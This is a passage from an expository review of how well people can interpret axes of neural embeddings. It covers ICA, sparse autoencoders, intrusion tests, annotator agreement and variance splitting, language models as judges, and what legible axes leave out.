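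The match is far from complete. When Yamagiwa and colleagues used the axes to translate English words into five languages, their first choice was correct 19% of the time with ICA and 1% with PCA. A mapping trained on pairs of translations reached 85%. Rotating and stretching each language's vectors at random had almost no effect on the ICA result, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary orientation that makes raw coordinates hard to compare.

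They also report an intrusion score of 1.57 for ICA and 1.13 for PCA, but no person took part in that test. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) explains that such a score compares the average distance between the intruder's vector and the top words' vectors with the average distance among the top words' vectors. A high score means that the model places the top words close together, but a reader may not see them as related.

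There is less evidence for current text-embedding models. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) applied ICA to 25 of them. In one multilingual model, the difference between English sentences and their French translations was concentrated in a single component, which therefore seems to represent language. Google's EmbeddingGemma showed no such concentration. The study mostly used 32 components. With more, ICA gave no clear result or failed to converge, probably because the datasets were small. It is unknown whether people could interpret hundreds of ICA axes in these models.

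### Single neurons or combinations of them?

Individual neurons in image networks are better candidates for readable axes than word-vector coordinates are, but learned combinations of neurons still have an advantage over single ones. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared explanations that use single neurons, which treat the code as local, with explanations that use combinations, which treat it as distributed. They tested both in ResNet50 and VGG16.

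Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a combination of neurons, along with nine contrasting images, and chose which of two new images matched the first group. Across three experiments with 481 people and 16,835 answers, combinations were consistently easier to recognise than single neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more readable than VGG16 only when people judged combinations, because ResNet50's neurons mix more patterns.

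For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten combinations from the layer's responses to them, and tested the one that was most often the strongest. These combinations were not a full set of axes for either network. The experiment shows that readable directions exist near the neurons people struggle with, but not that such directions account for everything in a layer.

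### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to cover a whole layer. Like SPINE, an SAE has an encoder that turns a dense vector into a longer, mostly empty one and a decoder that turns it back. If *x* is the original vector, the decoder's output is

*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

where each *d* is a learned direction, each *z* is the strength of the corresponding feature (also called a latent), and *b* is a constant vector. A common design keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero. Training then adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error in *x*.

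An SAE usually has many more features than the vector has dimensions. One reason is that a network may store more properties than dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. ICA can't find them all in that case, since it returns at most one axis per dimension.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intrusion test to text. They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, allowing 32 active features at a time. A judge saw five short passages, four that activated the feature and one intruder. They highlighted the words that activated the feature, and random words in the intruder. Passages came from all levels of activation, whereas the word tests used only the top of each axis.

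The researchers themselves served as the human judges. Across 56 features, they found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 78% where activation was highest. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. The random highlights may sometimes have made the intruder easier to spot, because scattered, unrelated words look different from a repeated pattern.

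Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, though each score came from only three to five questions. These correlations show that judges found the same features easy or hard, but not how often two judges chose the same passage or whether they had the same meaning in mind.

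The features also varied by degree rather than simply being on or off. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weak passage among strong ones up to 51% of the time, so the meaning someone reads off the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones.

### Would people describe the features alike?

An intrusion test can't show whether people would give a feature the same name. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to extract features from six vision transformers and analysed more than 13,000 responses from 377 participants. In one task, people clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they wrote a short description of the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured agreement as the average cosine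 similarity between embeddings of different people's descriptions.

Agreement was 0.52 for a network trained on labelled images and between 0.43 and 0.46 for four foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained without a fixed set of class labels. It is hard to say how much agreement a cosine of 0.5 represents, but the difference between the networks is informative. Five of the six networks, including the one trained on labelled images, were the same size and had SAEs with the same number of features. If illegibility came only from the choice of axes, one might expect the same method to make their features about equally readable. It didn't, so some of the difficulty may come from the representation itself, though the method might simply suit some networks better.

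Features active in a small part of the image tended to be more readable than diffuse ones. Colin and colleagues had already excluded features active on more than a tenth of image patches, so their sample was probably a little easier to read than the full set. People's confidence was a poor indicator of agreement, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest agreement.

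The study also tested the forced-choice task used in earlier work on images. When the researchers replaced the images that strongly activate a neuron with ones from the middle of the ranking, participants should have been right half the time. They were right 60% of the time for ResNet50 and 54% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the other option. Such tests therefore need a control. The word tests have a rough one, because Subramanian and colleagues' workers scored only 23% on the original GloVe axes, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so they evidently couldn't pick out the intruders by other cues.

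Agreement can look much higher when people judge an existing explanation. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers had a weighted kappa of 0.84 when they rated how plausible a system's interpretations of 40 SAE features were, but 0.58 when they assigned relation labels to the same features. Two people can both find a description plausible even if neither could have thought of it. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators matched a language model on 97.3% of their predictions about 30 features, but this measures agreement with the model rather than among the annotators.

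### More features, and what they leave over

Having more features doesn't reliably make them more legible. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of images that differed in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching SAE feature responded to the change. Very large feature sets could do worse on this test than moderate ones. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the standard measures of SAE quality, including sparsity, didn't correlate with one another or with a score for how well a written explanation predicts a feature's activity. They point out that a large, sparse set of nearly perpendicular directions needn't correspond to anything people recognise.

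Subramanian and colleagues saw the opposite effect of size in SPINE. With 2,000 or more dimensions, its axes became more readable, but its vectors became much less useful for other tasks. In the extreme case, every word could have its own axis. Anyone could read those axes, but the vectors would contain no information about how words relate. Even with 1,000 dimensions, SPINE's vectors correlated less with human similarity ratings than the original vectors did (0.65 instead of 0.67 for GloVe, and 0.63 instead of 0.68 for word2vec).

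An SAE's labels also don't cover the part of the vector that the decoder fails to reconstruct. Take the vector (3, 1) and an SAE that can use only the direction (1, 0), which everyone agrees to call "animal". Its closest reconstruction is (3, 0). The remaining (0, 1) accounts for a tenth of the vector's squared length, and the label doesn't describe it. An SAE can thus leave out part of "the rest" without making it legible. Paulo and Belrose mention that an earlier attempt to run a model on feature strengths predicted from explanations, instead of the real strengths, mostly failed.

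### Many legible axes, but how many per word?

The ICA results add direct evidence that word vectors for a whole vocabulary have far more than two or three legible axes. ICA gave 190 readable axis ends, even counting only those where all three of Musil and Mareček's annotators found the intruder. Guessing would give eight. Many of the axes people couldn't read must have been mixtures of axes they could read.

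Mathew and colleagues' claim was about single words, though, and none of these experiments asked people to read all the axes on which one word scores highly. In *Sparser is better*, Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) distinguish a readable axis from a readable vector, since a word with hundreds of active axes is hard to take in even if each axis is clear. They set a target of about ten active axes per word, based on psychological experiments on how many features people list or remember. Keeping only the 50 strongest values per word preserved most of the match with human similarity ratings in SPINE and SINr, but cutting to ten reduced it noticeably. A list short enough to read therefore leaves out information that affects how similar words appear, whether or not the missing axes are legible.

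"Subjective" is also a doubtful description of people's failure to read some axes. On Musil and Mareček's original word2vec axes, all three annotators chose the same wrong word on 12% of items, more often than they all chose the right one. Independent guesses would have produced the same wrong word only 3% of the time. On those items, the annotators shared a judgement about the words that didn't match the axis.

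## When annotators disagree, is the cause the axis, the task or the person?

Low agreement on an axis can have at least four causes:

- The axis has no pattern that people can see, so they guess.
- It has several patterns, and different people notice different ones.
- The task makes people answer when they have no view, as Mathew and colleagues' survey did by requiring five choices.
- People hold stably different views about what the words or pictures mean.

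Only the last of these causes is "subjective" in the ordinary sense. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) similarly argues that some of the variation between labels in machine-learning data is genuine, and comes from disagreement, subjectivity or questions with several plausible answers. Annotation projects usually try to minimise variation, on the assumption that every item has one right answer.

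### Splitting the variance

Suppose people rate how well each of several axes fits a word, on a scale from 1 to 7. We can write each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + axis + rater + rater-by-axis + error

The axis term is the shared judgment that some axes fit better than others. The rater term is a person's tendency to give high or low ratings to everything. The rater-by-axis term is one person's own view of one axis, and the error is whatever changes when that person rates the axis again.

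Say Ann gives hot–cold a 7 and big–small a 3, while Ben gives them a 3 and a 7. Both axes and both raters average 5, so all the variance is either rater-by-axis or error. We can't tell which from one round of ratings. If Ann and Ben repeat their ratings a week later, they have different views, but if they swap, they were probably guessing.

Without repeated ratings, a study can't separate random error from the most specific interaction. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* splits the variance in ratings of creative ideas into seven components, and the last one, about 14% of the variance, combines the two. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* estimates the interaction separately, so it can treat what remains as inconsistency.

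Two correlations are enough for a rough split. (Correlations ignore the rater term, since they don't change when someone rates everything a point higher.)

between two people = axis / (axis + rater-by-axis + error)

one person with themselves = (axis + rater-by-axis) / (axis + rater-by-axis + error)

Subtracting the correlation between two people's ratings from the correlation between one person's repeated ratings gives the share of variance due to stable personal views. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.2 and each person's repeated ratings at 0.25, personal views account for 5% of the variance and error for 75%. If the repeated ratings correlate at 0.8 instead, personal views account for 60% and error for 20%. A study that had each person rate only once would find a correlation of 0.2 in both cases.

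Even a large rater-by-axis term doesn't prove that an axis is subjective. On an axis that mixes cars with Italy, one person might notice the cars every time and another the Italian words. Their answers would consistently differ, but each would probably accept the other's label on seeing it. To tell whether raters noticed different patterns or disagree about the same one, a study also has to show them one another's answers.

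### Scales between opposites, rated twice

Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, made this split for scales much like POLAR's. They had 100 students in Vienna rate three abstract artworks, and the separate lines and colours from them, on 14 scales such as warm–cold and soft–hard. Everyone did this twice, at least two days apart. The main measure was the private share of the repeatable variance:

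private share = rater-by-picture / (picture + rater-by-picture)

For whole artworks, the private share was below half on only three scales: warm–cold (0.34), happy–sad (0.41) and heavy–light (0.43). It was 0.86 for like–dislike and 0.97 for interesting–uninteresting. In a repeat with 50 new participants, the same three scales were again below half, as were two others that had been close to half the first time.

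Three shared scales out of 14 seem close to Mathew and colleagues' two or three dimensions per word, but the number varied with what people were rating, from one for combinations of lines to six for combinations of colours. Agreement on warm–cold rose from 0.34 for whole artworks to 0.96 for combinations of lines, which were all black, while agreement on passive–active fell from 0.75 for whole artworks to 0.26 for single lines. Agreement therefore depends on whether a scale suits the thing people are rating, rather than on the scale alone. Specker and colleagues expect agreement to be higher when people use only suitable scales, as art critics do.

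The exact values are uncertain because the picture term for whole artworks comes from only three pictures. The private share also leaves out error and doesn't measure how large the repeatable variance is, so the 0.96 for black lines could be 96% of a very small variance.

### Agreeing that a dimension is unreadable

In the art study, participants had to rate every picture on every scale. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* let people answer that they saw no pattern, and did so for far more dimensions than earlier studies of neural networks.

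The researchers recorded how the second-to-last layer of each of 162 vision models represents 22,248 pictures of objects. For each model, they calculated how similar the representations of every pair of pictures were and broke these similarities down into 50 non-negative dimensions, which gave 8,100 dimensions in total. They sorted similar dimensions into 1,059 groups and chose one from each group for people to rate.

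For each dimension, participants saw the 64 pictures with the highest values, with at most one per kind of object. They chose one of four labels: "semantic" if the pictures shared an object or concept, "visual" if they shared something like a colour or texture, "both", or "neither". Of the 570 participants, 432 remained after an attention check, which left about six ratings per dimension.

To measure reliability, the researchers repeatedly split each dimension's raters in half and counted how often both halves had the same majority label.

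| Majority label | Median split-half agreement |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.77 |
| Visual | 0.49 |
| Semantic | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.35 |

People agreed most about dimensions in which they saw no pattern, so an axis can be illegible without being subjective. They agreed least about dimensions that most raters labelled "both" semantic and visual. Of the raters who disagreed with that label, 44% chose "semantic" and 42% chose "visual", as we would expect if each had noticed one of two real patterns.

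"Neither" may also have been the most common label, which would raise agreement on it somewhat. But people weren't choosing it by default. The researchers had calculated how consistently each dimension recurs in the other models. Among the dimensions that recurred least, 78% had "neither" as their majority label, compared with 4% among those that recurred most. Recurring dimensions were also easier to interpret at three earlier depths of the networks, where people rated another 2,098 dimensions. A measure computed from the models alone therefore predicts legibility, which suggests that legibility isn't mainly a matter of personal taste.

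The labels also match other measurements. For the dimensions that people called purely semantic or purely visual, the researchers tested how well word-based and image-based measures could predict each dimension's values. Comparing how well the two types of measure did identified the semantic dimension in 90% of pairs containing one of each kind.

We can't tell from these results what share of a typical model's dimensions people can interpret. A dimension found in a hundred models may count only once among the 1,059 items, the same as a dimension found in one model, so the sample probably overrepresents dimensions peculiar to single models. The four labels are also as coarse as those Mahner and colleagues' experts used. Each participant saw only one dimension twice, and the reliability figures don't use those repeats, so the figures can't separate personal views from error.

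### Stable differences in what words mean

People have stable but different views, even about ordinary nouns. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or US politician, from a set of ten of each, and then answered them all again. Their two answers matched 88% of the time.

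The paper reports that reliability between people averaged 50%, and interprets this to mean that two people were as likely to disagree as to agree. That can't be right for questions with two options. If a share *p* of people choose the first option, two people picked at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below 0.5. An average of 50% would mean that people split evenly on every question, including the one about the finch, the whale and the penguin. The paper also gives a range of 33 to 62% for individual words, and 33% is impossible for plain agreement in a large group. The 50% must be some other measure, so we can't compare it directly with the 88%.

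Marti and colleagues got better evidence by sorting people into groups by their answers. Their statistical model was biased toward few groups and allowed for as much inconsistency as people showed on the repeated questions. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. If everyone had the same concept of a finch and only made occasional mistakes, they should have found one group for that word. The probability that two people belonged to the same group was 14 to 70% for animals and 13 to 33% for politicians.

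A second experiment comes closer to labelling an axis. A thousand people judged whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or politician, again answering every question twice, and they repeated their own answers 86% of the time. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. This resembles the pattern Mathew and colleagues proposed, though people agreed almost universally on many more than two or three adjectives.

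Both experiments repeated the questions within one session, so some people may have remembered their answers. The art study's two-day gap makes it a stronger test of whether views last. People who disagree about whether a seal is graceful may also have the same idea of seals and disagree only about what "graceful" means.

People were also largely unaware of these differences. Across most levels of actual agreement, they guessed that about two thirds of others would answer as they did. This may help explain why confidence poorly predicted agreement in Colin and colleagues' study. According to the review *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), people also agree poorly on what falls under a concept and what defines it, and even experts agree poorly on definitions.

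Disagreement over labels can be systematic too. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, which found that people disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and that the pattern of disagreement is reproducible, which it wouldn't be if the cause were random slips.

Low agreement can come from several valid readings of an item or from annotators guessing. In Chun and colleagues' own data, three trained annotators inferred a speaker's emotion in 300 scenes of sarcasm, passive aggression and other indirect speech. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.06 and 0.25, depending on the type of scene, and they attribute this low agreement to several valid readings. In one scene, someone tells a sibling who is leaving before dinner that it's fine and "don't worry about me". The annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy. Several readings are plausible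 there, but with one label per annotator, the data can't rule out that some of them were guessing.

### How many raters?

Whether people seem to agree also depends on how many of them a study averages. If single ratings by different people correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* people, which is the correlation we would expect with the average of another *k*:

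reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, as in the earlier example about groups of 24, it gives these values:

| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.86 |

A researcher with a panel of three might call an axis subjective, even though the same axis would look well established with a panel of 24. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a similar pattern in people's ratings of the beauty of photographs. Two people's ratings correlated at only 0.40 on average, but when the researchers split the raters in half, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976. By the formula, that would take about 60 people per half.

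The formula works the same way whether people guess or have different views. If *n* people each rate every axis *m* times, the reliability of the overall average becomes

reliability = axis / (axis + rater-by-axis/*n* + error/(*nm*))

In both earlier cases, single ratings correlate at 0.2 between people. Having the same three people rate every axis ten times instead of once measures their opinions more precisely but doesn't make those opinions more representative. Reliability therefore rises from 0.43 to 0.83 where most of the variance is error, but only to 0.49 where most of it comes from personal views.

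### Can language models replace annotators?

Large panels and repeats cost money, and researchers now often use language models instead. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, tested how well GPT-5-mini could replace people in judging sparse autoencoder features. Three annotators read passages that activated a feature, summarized the feature in a sentence and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. Each did this for 30 features, making 450 predictions. For each annotator, between 435 and 440 predictions matched the model's, which gives the 97.3% agreement mentioned earlier.

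The study also scored each feature by how good its predictions were, and the human and model scores correlated at only 0.74 on average (0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the three annotators). This is compatible with the match rate, which counts passages, because the correlation compares features. If most features have similar scores, a dozen different predictions can be enough to change their order.

The match rate is also weak evidence that the readings were correct. In the main experiments, GPT-5-mini's predictions were right about 92% of the time. If people were right equally often and made independent mistakes, they would match the model on only 85% of passages. Assuming the 30 features were typical, a 97% match means that people and the model mostly made the same mistakes, so they shared a partly wrong idea of what activates a feature. Jin and colleagues compared only the predictions, so the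 three annotators could have written quite different sentences.

Models do worse at deciding what kind of pattern a dimension has. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, three models described each of the 1,059 dimensions, and two models used the descriptions to assign one of four labels. Their labels matched the human majority for 52% of dimensions. Single human raters matched the majority 65% of the time, though their own votes presumably counted toward it.

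Getting several models to agree doesn't solve the problem. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters.

| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
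| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, models agreed with each other about as well as people did. If both groups had been judging the same thing, a model and a person should have agreed about equally well, but their correlation was much lower. Dividing that correlation by the geometric mean of the model-model and person-person correlations estimates how well the average of a great many models would correlate with the average of a great many people. The result is 0.58 for acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. Adding models to the panel makes its average more reliable, but can't raise its correlation with the human average above these values. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that averages of several models converge on the models' shared judgement instead of the human one.

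They also warn that it is unfair to compare the models' correlation with an average rating to the correlation between two people, because an average contains less noise than a single rating and is easier to match. On task quality, using the average of all three people raises the models' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, which is above the 0.474 between two people.

Task quality was the only criterion with a checkable answer. Intrusion tests also have checkable answers, which may be why a model's scores tracked human scores so closely in Paulo and Belrose's study. There is no correct answer to check for what an axis means to people. Models are also poor evidence of how much people differ. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) used Marti and colleagues' similarity questions to compare models with people, and concluded that alignment, the training that fits a model to human preferences,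 reduces its conceptual diversity. A panel of such models could make a subjective axis look shared. Models are better suited to screening thousands of axes before people judge a selection.

### A study that could settle it

None of the studies of network axes so far combines the features needed to separate the four causes. One that did could work as follows:

1. Take 200 axes from one representation, spread over all variance ranks from first to last. Include both principal components and axes chosen for readability.
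2. Add 100 controls. Half are random directions, and half are random sets of words or pictures that belong to no axis. A random direction may pick up some real pattern, whereas a random set can have one only by accident.
3. Have 24 people describe each item in their own words, with as many labels as they like and a "no pattern" option. Give another group the same items without that option.
4. Repeat a quarter of the items with the same people at least a week later.
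5. Show everyone the labels that others gave, mixed with labels from unrelated axes, and ask which ones fit.

Each cause would leave a different trace:

| Cause | First answer | A week later | Other people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible pattern | "No pattern", about as often as for random sets | Same | Fit no better than unrelated ones |
| Several patterns | A few recurring labels | Same label or another of the few | Fit |
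| Forced guessing | Scattered labels, but only without the "no pattern" option | Different | Fit no better than unrelated ones |
| Different views | Different labels | Same | Don't fit, though people keep their own |

To test Mathew and colleagues' claim, the study also needs a part that ranks axes by salience. For each of, say, 50 words, people would see axes from the whole ranking, including the middle ranks that the POLAR survey skipped, and tick however many they thought fitted.

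The first part would need 7,200 descriptions and 1,800 repeats from the main group. The vision study collected about 6,500 usable ratings and paid €0.75 per six-minute session. Writing descriptions takes longer than choosing among four labels, and the second group and the single words would add to the total, but the cost would still be modest.

If people share a few axes and the rest are subjective, most of the lower-ranked axes should fall in the last row of the table. The vision study's results suggest that many of them more likely belong in the first row, at least in image networks.

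## What does an explanation made only of legible axes leave out?

Even perfect annotator agreement on a few axes doesn't show how much of a vector those axes explain. For example, a vector of length 1 might have 100 coordinates, of which three are legible, with values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the other 97 are about 0.063 each. The legible three account for 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.61, or 61%, of the squared length. The other 97 together account for the remaining 39%, although each accounts for less than 0.5%.

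If a second input has the same three legible values, its cosine with the first is 0.61 plus the dot product of the two remainders. That dot product can be anything from −0.39 to 0.39, so the cosine can be anything from 0.22 to 1. If the remainders are unrelated, the cosine will usually be between 0.53 and 0.69. A search engine that ranks by cosine could put one input at the top and the other far down. An explanation built from the three legible axes would be the same for both, and every annotator might accept it.

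In general, if the legible axes hold a share *c* of each vector's squared length, two inputs that match on all of those axes can have a cosine as low as 2*c* − 1. To guarantee a cosine of at least 0.9, the legible axes must hold 95% of the squared length, which in this example means labelling another 85 axes.

Small values also add up. If the next layer reads the direction that weights the 97 small coordinates equally, it gets a value of 0.62, slightly more than the largest legible coordinate. We therefore can't tell from the size of each coordinate how much the network relies on them together.

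### Removing half the coordinates

We can test how much real embeddings depend on their many coordinates by deleting some. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) did this with six text encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. They deleted either the last half of the coordinates or a random half, repeating the random deletion ten times. For comparison, they also halved the number of dimensions with PCA. The table gives the percentage of original performance that remained.

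| Model | Retrieval, random half | Retrieval, PCA | Classification, random half | Classification, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

The average loss from random deletion was under 5% on both kinds of task, though Contriever lost 12.7% on retrieval. Results varied little between the ten random selections, and deleting the last half had similar results.

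The small variation in performance between random selections matters most here. If three coordinates held all the information, a random half would include all three about one time in eight and none equally often, so performance would vary widely. If every property is spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates, any random half still holds about half of each property, and cosines typically change by only about 0.03. The results fit the second case much better. In such a distributed code, deleting coordinates blurs every property a little instead of erasing some completely.

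Takeshita and colleagues explain this somewhat differently. They deleted one coordinate at a time and found many whose removal slightly improved the average score, including 430 of E5-large's 1,024 coordinates on classification. Deleting a random half would then remove helpful and harmful coordinates together. When they deleted only the helpful ones, performance fell much faster, so the choice of coordinates does matter if someone uses the test results to make it.

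It is less clear that the harmful coordinates are harmful in general. Deleting any single coordinate of E5-large changed its score by less than 0.001, so chance could easily determine which deletions looked like improvements. In MPNet, just over 20% of the coordinates were harmful on five of 13 retrieval datasets, which is about what we would expect if each coordinate had an independent 38% chance of being harmful on each dataset. In either case, performance does not depend on just a handful of coordinates.

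In the PCA columns, the half of the dimensions that PCA keeps accounts for almost all of the classification performance, so the useful information is less evenly spread over principal components than over raw coordinates. But that half is still between 192 and 2,048 dimensions, far more than anyone has proposed to label for a single input.

The effect of a deletion also depends on the task. When Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of the last hidden layer of Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy fell from 68% to about 58% on a multiple-choice knowledge test and from 76% to about 1% on school mathematics problems. A written solution needs many correct words in a row, so small errors can accumulate. If each word is right 97% of the time, a 100-word solution is entirely right only about 5% of the time. An explanation that covers enough of a vector for one task may therefore be useless for another.

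### Clear names, misleading values

The axes an explanation includes can also mislead, even when everyone understands their names. In an example from Mathew and colleagues, the top five POLAR scales for "unlock" were foolish–intelligent, mobile–stationary, curve–square, fool–smart and innocent–trouble, but the human judges preferred fee–freebie and power–weakness.

Mathew and colleagues attribute this to the text used to train the embeddings. A plausible guess is that web pages often discuss unlocking mobile phones and smartphones, which would explain "mobile" and perhaps "smart". If so, the scores reflect how people use the word, but the names of the scales misdescribe that use, because a reader would take "intelligent" and "smart" to refer to mental ability.

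Engler and colleagues found that "doctor" scored strongly towards "guilty" on the innocent–guilty scale. They suggest that people write more about guilty doctors than innocent ones because stories about innocent doctors are less interesting. The scale's name is legible, but the word's score may reflect what gets into the news rather than what people think of doctors. The pseudo-inverse could also explain the score, since a large weight on one scale may partly offset weights on others.

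The same problem affects explanations of a model's decisions. Engler and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors for positive and negative film reviews and found the scales where the two averages differed most. Negative reviews were sharper, more unpleasant, more endemic and more tasteless. "Unpleasant" and "tasteless" make sense, but "sharp" as opposed to "dull" is usually praise, and it is hard to see what "endemic" as opposed to "cosmopolitan" has to do with a bad film. The comparison also doesn't test whether the model uses these scales to make its decisions.

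### One direction, several meanings

A pattern that annotators see clearly may come from the texts they were shown rather than from the axis. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons (here, coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector). For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

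To see how common this was, the researchers took sentences from four datasets and showed annotators sets of ten. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained those that ranked highest along a random direction, and some contained sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Split |
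|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators rarely disagreed about whether a neuron's top sentences had a pattern. But each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four datasets, and random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons. Having more annotators read sentences from one dataset would only have made a misleading label look better supported.

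Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of the illusion to how BERT's embedding space is laid out. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so each has a different group of neighbours farthest along the same direction. The annotators contributed too, with one reporting 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56.

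Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increased in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. Many of these were ordinary words such as "can" and "is". Such a trend is hard to notice in the ten top-ranked sentences, so annotators could easily miss the consistent meaning and report an accidental one.

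### Testing labels by prediction and intervention

A label implies predictions about new inputs, and researchers increasingly test them. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) did so for sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 3 27B. A feature labeled "violent content", for example, should respond to violent content in any language. Serbian allows a particularly clean test because the same words can be written in either Latin or Cyrillic script.

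Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne kept only features whose labels described content and that responded to both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it.

The features then missed the Serbian version up to four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase, and nothing in the labels indicated this. They missed Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as in Latin script. The fourfold gap is an upper bound because the selection favoured English and Russian, but this bias doesn't affect the comparison between scripts. Karne also recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, so some may have responded earlier in the sentence.

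Accurately predicting human ratings of word properties from embeddings is weaker evidence that the two share knowledge than researchers often assume. In *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025), a mapping from BERT reached a correlation of 0.74 with one set of such ratings, against 0.01 for random numbers. But the study found that nonsense scores could give equally good results.

Interventions can mislead too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a counterexample, which simple numbers can illustrate. Suppose a network's output is the sum of its second and third coordinates. Input A is (1, 0, 1) and input B is (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. Intervening on the second could change the output, but it is zero for both inputs, so the whole difference in output comes from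 the third.

A scores 0.71 and B scores 0 on the axis (1, 1, 0)/√2, so a label that distinguishes A from B seems to fit. Giving B the same value as A along this axis turns B into (0.5, 0.5, 0) and raises its output to 0.5, halfway to A's. The label and the intervention both look right, but the axis leaves out the coordinate that normally causes the difference in output. Changing the first two coordinates separately would reveal the problem, because changing the first doesn't affect the output and the second never varies without intervention. Such checks are more important in real models, where steering along one axis also moves an input along others that overlap with it.

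### Describing regions instead of axes

An explanation doesn't have to read axes one at a time. One alternative describes the region of the space where an input lies. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2025) applied this to embeddings that place texts by the same author close together. The method has four steps:

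1. Average the vectors of each author's documents and group similar authors into clusters.
2. Have a language model describe the writing style of every document, then merge similar descriptions. This gave 1,470 style features, such as "passive voice".
3. Describe each cluster by the features that are more frequent in it than in the whole collection.
4. Find the clusters nearest to a new document and combine their descriptions.

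Alshomary and colleagues measured how much of the original space is preserved when documents are represented only by their similarity to the cluster centres. The resulting similarities between documents correlated with the original ones at 0.79, compared with 0.23 to 0.56 for ready-made lists of style features. A correlation of 0.79 accounts for 62% of the variance, leaving 38% unexplained.

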